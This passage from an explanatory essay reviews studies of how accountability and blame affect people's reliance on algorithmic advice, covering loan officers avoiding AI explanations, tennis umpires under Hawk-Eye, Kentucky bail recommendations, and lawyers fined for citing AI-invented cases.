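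Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people want explanations of an AI's predictions. The experiment varied pay rather than accountability, but it shows how people avoid knowledge they might have to answer for. The 2,512 participants, recruited online (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*), acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They considered pairs of unemployed people who each wanted a real $10,000 loan. An AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could choose whether to see these predictions and an explanation of them.

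Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants looked at the predictions, but only about 45% looked at the explanations. People paid for repayment were more likely than the others to look at the predictions. But they were about nine percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation when they knew it might involve race and gender.

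Participants who were paid for repayment had a financial reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split of the money, and lending to a borrower with a 90% chance of default puts most of the bonus at risk. Saving reading time wasn't the only reason for avoiding explanations, since the difference in avoidance nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. It also faded when the explanation was described as purely financial.

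Chan let participants penalise others who were paid for repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had played a part in the recommendation. Those who avoided the explanation may have misjudged how others would see this, or they may mainly have wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves.

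People can also undervalue explanations when they have no moral reason to avoid them. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be too harsh. Instead, they offered 25.6% less for it. After a short tutorial on this reasoning, they offered 23.7% more.

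This second result resembles the mistakes on the card task in Nairobi, which a bonus did little to fix. A loan officer may need a similar tutorial before she sees why an explanation is worth opening. The first result is more worrying for a bank that pays its officers for repaid loans, because the bonus that makes them study the AI's predictions may also stop them from asking whether the AI discriminates. The bank could show the explanation automatically.

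### Accuracy, reasoning or use of the machine

Some of the disagreement between the accountability experiments may come from what people had to answer for.

| Experiment | What people answered for, or what others could see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Overall performance or accuracy | Fewer errors |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Other parts of the task | No such reduction |
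| Kupfer and colleagues | The reasoning behind a selection | No more checking and no better choices |
| Almog | Accuracy and use of AI, compared with accuracy alone | Less use of AI and lower accuracy |

The first and last experiments are consistent with the idea that people improve whatever they think the evaluator will judge. Students held accountable for accuracy became more accurate. Freelancers whose use of AI was visible used less of it, even though their accuracy was also visible and they were told that only accuracy mattered. If this is right, a manager who wants accurate decisions should evaluate employees on their accuracy and not on how often they accept the machine's advice.

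But this can't explain everything. Kupfer and colleagues' participants expected to explain their reasoning, which should have encouraged them to check the applicants' details but didn't. Mosier and colleagues' pilots did not respond to imposed accountability either. The strength of the message and people's existing habits probably matter too.

A difference between the tasks could also explain much of the contrast. In the flight simulator, people could find the right answer by looking at a gauge, so a more suspicious person made fewer errors. Almog's workers had no such check, and the AI was better than any of them, so more suspicion could help only if they knew when the AI was wrong. Making the simulator students' use of the aid visible might have helped them by discouraging them from following wrong instructions. Researchers could test this by varying both what the evaluator sees and whether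 people can check the machine's answer.

Almog's experiment also can't show whether accountability itself helps or hurts, because the HR specialist judged everyone's accuracy. It shows only the effect of letting the evaluator see people's use of AI as well. None of these experiments showed the evaluator how much effort people had made. For example, Kupfer and colleagues recorded which pages people opened but did not tell them that anyone would judge them on it. A bank could give its reviewers a log of the documents an officer opened before accepting a recommendation. The officer might then read more of them, or just click through every page.

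A trial that runs until December 2027 will test a different question, which is who answers for the machine's errors. In Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, the registered plan is for about 400 people to forecast demand for products, most of them with an AI's help. Some will learn that they are responsible for errors the AI makes, and others that a separate team of analysts is. The researchers will measure reliance as the share of the distance that people move towards the AI's forecast:

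weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecasts sales of 100, sees the AI's forecast of 140 and settles on 110 has given the AI's forecast a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. The trial will also measure the forecasts' accuracy, so it can show whether a change in reliance makes them more accurate.

A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will separate three things that employers often introduce together: who takes the blame for an error, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether people can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment will have about 80 people per group, enough to detect a moderate difference but probably not one as small as Almog's 2.7-point drop in accuracy.

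## Professionals who answer for decisions made with machines

Umpires, judges, lawyers and doctors answer for their decisions in public, and a mistake can make them lose an election or a lawsuit. Their records show how people behave when the consequences are real. However, researchers usually rely on changes they did not control, such as a new law or a new machine, and other things often changed at the same time. Most of the records below suggest that professionals respond to the risk of blame, but often by changing which mistakes they make.

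### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge umpires' calls. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, works out where the ball landed, and a large screen shows the result to the whole stadium. If the result differs from the umpire's call, it replaces the call. Umpires make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they can't save effort by accepting it.

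In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared 109 men's matches played before players could make challenges with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so they could check the umpires' original calls against the same standard in both periods. The table covers balls that landed within 10 centimetres of a line.

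| Mistakes per 100 calls | Before challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Called in, but the ball was out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Called out, but the ball was in | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All original mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Umpires made 8% fewer mistakes overall, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), an article about an earlier version of the research. The 2026 version's estimate, adjusted for differences between matches, is similar but not statistically significant. There is at least no sign that umpires became careless because Hawk-Eye would correct them.

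The change is clearer in the closest calls. When a ball landed within two centimetres of a line, umpires called it in 49% of the time, up from 43%. Mistakes on balls just outside the line rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while mistakes on balls just inside it fell by an estimated 4.1 points. On close serves, the overall mistake rate rose by 7.3 points from a baseline of 32%. Serves are much faster than other shots, and Kellogg Insight suggests that umpires were already watching them as closely as they could. If so, the pressure could only change how they called the balls they weren't sure about.

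Almog and colleagues think umpires favoured "in" because a wrong "out" call is harder to correct. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players can dispute that decision too. When a ball called in was really out, the correction usually settles who won the point.

When players could challenge calls, they got 34% of wrong "in" calls corrected but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires still moved towards wrong "in" calls, so they do not seem to have been choosing the mistake that was less likely to come to light. This suggests that they minded the argument after a correction more than the correction itself.

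Umpires also seemed to react to corrections within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, they shifted their later close calls in the direction that would avoid repeating the mistake. The shift was about nine percentage points larger for each wrong "out" call than for each wrong "in" call (p = 0.032).

### Caring twice as much about one mistake

*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), the first version of the tennis paper, estimated how much umpires cared about each kind of mistake. It concluded that Hawk-Eye made them care twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out.

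Suppose an umpire thinks there is a chance q that a ball was in. If she calls it out, she is wrong with probability q. If she calls it in, she is wrong with probability 1 − q. Let W be how bad a wrong "out" call is for her, compared with a wrong "in" call. She does best to call the ball in if

q × W > 1 − q, or q > 1 / (1 + W)

If she minds both mistakes equally, W is 1 and she calls a ball "in" when she is more than 50% sure it was in. If she comes to mind a wrong "out" call twice as much as a wrong "in" call, W is 2 and she needs to be only 33% sure. She would then change her call from "out" to "in" for a ball she thinks is 40% likely to have been in.

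Nobody can observe W, so the researchers inferred it from the recorded mistakes, asking which weights would lead an umpire to make them if she also chose how much attention to pay. The estimate depends heavily on how the model treats attention. When Almog and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, the estimate fell from twice as much to 37% more, which would lower the threshold only from 50% to about 42%. The 2026 version leaves the estimate out of its main text. The direction of the shift is therefore much better established than the doubling.

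Even the shift could have another cause, because nearly all the matches without challenges were played earlier and tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the gap between the changes on either side of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The data also don't identify individual umpires. Umpires gained a reviewer, a public audience for corrections and regular feedback all at once, so the design can't show which of these mattered or whether a human reviewer would have had the same effect.

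If a bank let an AI system overturn its loan officers' decisions, the officers might also err towards refusing loans, because a wrong refusal is easier to undo than a wrong approval. The bank can approve a refused applicant the next day, but it can't easily take back a loan it has paid out.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. In Kentucky, court staff filled in a checklist about each defendant and told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. A pending case, for example, added seven points, and a total of 14 or more meant high risk.

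In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses data on about 131,000 cases to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. It can do this because the checklist did not change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant they already knew to be low or moderate risk. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share of lenient decisions, which required no money, rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

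However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Part of the rise could therefore have come from the prediction. Albright dealt with this by comparing defendants just on either side of the dividing lines:

1. After the law, defendants just below the high-risk line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it.
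2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because the two groups had different risk labels and somewhat different criminal records. The recommendation seems to have added the other 6.2 points. Since only 16% of those just above the line got a lenient decision, this is an increase of about 40%.
3. The line between low and moderate risk shows how many judges were already using the labels, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of it. After the law, the gap there was 9.9 points, only 2.0 more than before. This implies that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases.
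4. In the other 20%, the law may have added the effect of the label as well. That effect is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, and a fifth of it is 1.6. Subtracting this from 6.2 leaves 4.6 points, an increase of about 30%.

The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge is lenient if

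m × B < d × D

Let m be the chance that the defendant commits a crime or misses court after a lenient decision, and B the blame the judge would face for it. Let d be the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and D how much this bothers the judge. She is lenient if m × B is less than d × D. Suppose d × D is 1 and B is 5, so she is lenient if m is below 20%. If the recommendation lets her pass a fifth of the blame to the legislature, B falls to 4 and she is lenient up to 25%, even though she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

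In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) quotes Albright's view that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright also mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

But the Kentucky data contain no measure of blame. They show that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, and blame is only one possible explanation. Judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged them from overruling the recommendation, much as having to type in a figure discouraged people from rejecting an AI's suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

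The increase also doesn't show that judges thought harder or decided better. They still made each decision in a few minutes on the phone. Judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases. The legislature wanted more leniency, so it set the threshold such that 90% of cases received a lenient recommendation, and this moved judges part of the way towards the policy it wanted.

### Judges before an election

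Some American judges have to win elections to keep their jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares the bail decisions that judges made with an algorithm's recommendations at different times around competitive partisan elections.

Judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. The share of defendants who committed crimes or missed court before trial changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

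This is slightly surprising, because one might expect following an algorithm more often to help. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of another study by the same three researchers, reports that most judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm and only a small fraction did better. Perhaps the elections affected too few cases to change the overall misconduct rate, or perhaps many of the extra people in jail would have caused no trouble if released.

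Voters also fail to meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for a useful audience. A judge can guess their views, since a crime by someone she released is easier to use against her in a campaign than her jailing of someone harmless. Most voters never hear her reasoning, and few know much about predicting crime. Judges therefore have reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Albright cites earlier work by Angelova and colleagues in which judges became harsher after police arrested another local defendant for a violent crime, although that arrest had nothing to do with the cases they were deciding.

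The timing suggests that the scrutiny didn't create a lasting habit, but the result applies only to partisan elections. It can't show how the same judges would respond to a review by experienced colleagues who asked how they had used the algorithm.

### Lawyers and invented cases

In the first three settings, the machine corrected people or advised them. Lawyers also use AI to write documents that they then sign, and the AI sometimes invents the court cases it cites. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

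Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually false citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 such cases in the United States and 587 that involved a lawyer.

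Courts' responses have varied widely, and many courts only issued a warning. In the database, one lawyer in Connecticut paid $500, while another in Colorado had to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. A German court reduced an expert's fee to zero. The largest amount Vaquill found for an American lawyer was $110,204, in Oregon, but the median was $3,000. Fewer than a third of the lawyers' cases led to any payment, and about a fifth led to a professional sanction.

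These penalties might look ineffective, because the number of American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. But the number of cases depends on four things:

cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody checks properly × share that a court notices and writes about

The penalties are mainly meant to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 documents with AI's help in one year and courts find invented citations in 200 of them. The next year, lawyers file 400,000 and courts find invented citations in 400 of them. The number of cases has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

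Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. This shows that use is growing, but someone who used AI for one email counts the same as someone who used it for every brief. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting invented cases.

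The number of new cases has begun to fall, and the fall is just as hard to interpret. According to Robert, the database gained 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which would reduce the second factor but not the third. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found no steady improvement across several of OpenAI's GPT models, but the newest one it mentions, GPT-5.1, is no longer current.

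Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from before that quarter.

Fines have not become more common per case, so they are a less likely cause of the fall. Langham (2026) reports 97 monetary sanctions in 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and 58 in 668 cases from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). These figures include people without lawyers, and courts may still impose penalties in some of the 2026 cases.

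A rough calculation suggests why a typical fine might not change much. Suppose a lawyer would need two hours, worth $600, to check every citation in a brief. If the only penalty were a $3,000 fine, checking would pay for itself only if an unchecked brief had more than a 20% chance of drawing the fine. With a $110,000 penalty, that threshold would fall to about 0.5%. Lawyers also risk their reputations and their clients' cases, so many have reason to check regardless of the fine. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

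Oregon is a better place to test deterrence because its Court of Appeals has a schedule of fines for false citations, which lets lawyers work out the penalty in advance. Researchers could compare the number of false-citation cases there before and after the schedule was introduced with the number in neighbouring states. ComplexDiscovery describes a lawyer whose brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations. Under the schedule, his fine would have been at least $16,500, but the court limited it to $10,000 because he had adopted new procedures for checking his work.

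That court gave some credit for a better process. Other courts have considered how lawyers behaved after someone noticed the problem. According to Vaquill, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. In the $110,204 case, the court found that removing the fake cases while leaving the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. Defensive bolstering can therefore cost lawyers money, though it carried no penalty in Tetlock's laboratory.

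Courts have also given lawyers a reason to check the cases their opponents cite. The ABA Journal reports an appeal in which a man complained that the trial court had relied on two fake cases. The other side had introduced them, but his own lawyer had not pointed out that they were fake and had cited them in a draft order for the judge to sign. The appeals court held that he had lost the right to complain.

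### Radiologists and mock jurors

A radiologist who examines a scan with an AI system may later have to explain to a jury why she disagreed with it. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who was being sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

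The researchers varied only what participants read about the AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
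| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more if the AI had found the problem than if no AI was used, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. If the AI had also missed the problem, that did little to reduce blame, and the small differences from using no AI were not statistically significant.

Information about the AI's errors reduced the blame, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the brain bleed. When participants knew that half of the AI's alerts were false, they could see why a careful radiologist might dismiss one.

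If real juries think this way, a radiologist can protect herself by acting on every alert, but healthy patients would then get unnecessary tests when alerts are false. The experiment tested only cases of missed disease, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alert and caused harm.

The participants also read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The experiment did not observe any radiologists at work either. Some evidence suggests that radiologists respond to the different consequences of mistakes. Almog and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which less skilled radiologists were more averse to missing pneumonia and tended to diagnose it in more healthy patients.

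### When advice protects and when it exposes

Agreeing with a machine seems to have protected Kentucky's judges but did little for the radiologists. This is possibly because the judges could share the blame with the legislature, which had told them what to do, while an AI that misses the same brain bleed as a radiologist has only made the same mistake. The lawyers got no protection, because courts hold whoever signs a document responsible for checking it, whatever tool produced it.

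Professionals therefore seem to be protected only if someone with authority has endorsed following the advice. The public may also have to respect the advice itself. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that risk scores can misrepresent risks in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

A person can face blame for ignoring advice that nobody told her to follow, if the advice is on record and people can see a bad outcome. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist on overruling an algorithm that had rated someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

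The loan officer is in much the same position as the bail judges, because people find out when she approves a bad loan but not when she wrongly refuses one.

| | She lends and the borrower defaults | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended lending** | She can share the blame if the bank told her to follow the AI | No visible mistake, though she may have to explain the override |
| **AI recommended refusing** | She ignored a warning | No visible mistake |

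Suppose she gets 1 unit of credit for a good loan and B units of blame for a default. If p is the chance of default, she lends if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × B, or p < 1 / (1 + B)

If B is 9 when she decides without an AI, she lends to anyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If a recommendation to lend cuts her blame to 4, she accepts risks of up to 20%. If a recommendation to refuse raises it to 19, she accepts only risks below 5%. These figures are invented, and they assume she already knows everything the AI knows. Even so, she lends to an applicant with an 8% chance of default when she has no AI, but refuses the same applicant when the AI advises against lending.

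The bank employs the loan reviewer to notice when the AI is wrong, but overriding the AI when it rejects a sound applicant is the riskiest thing she can do for her career. The jurors' response to false alerts suggests that she would be safer if everyone knew how often the system rejects people who would have repaid. To find that out, the bank would have to lend to some of the applicants it rejects.
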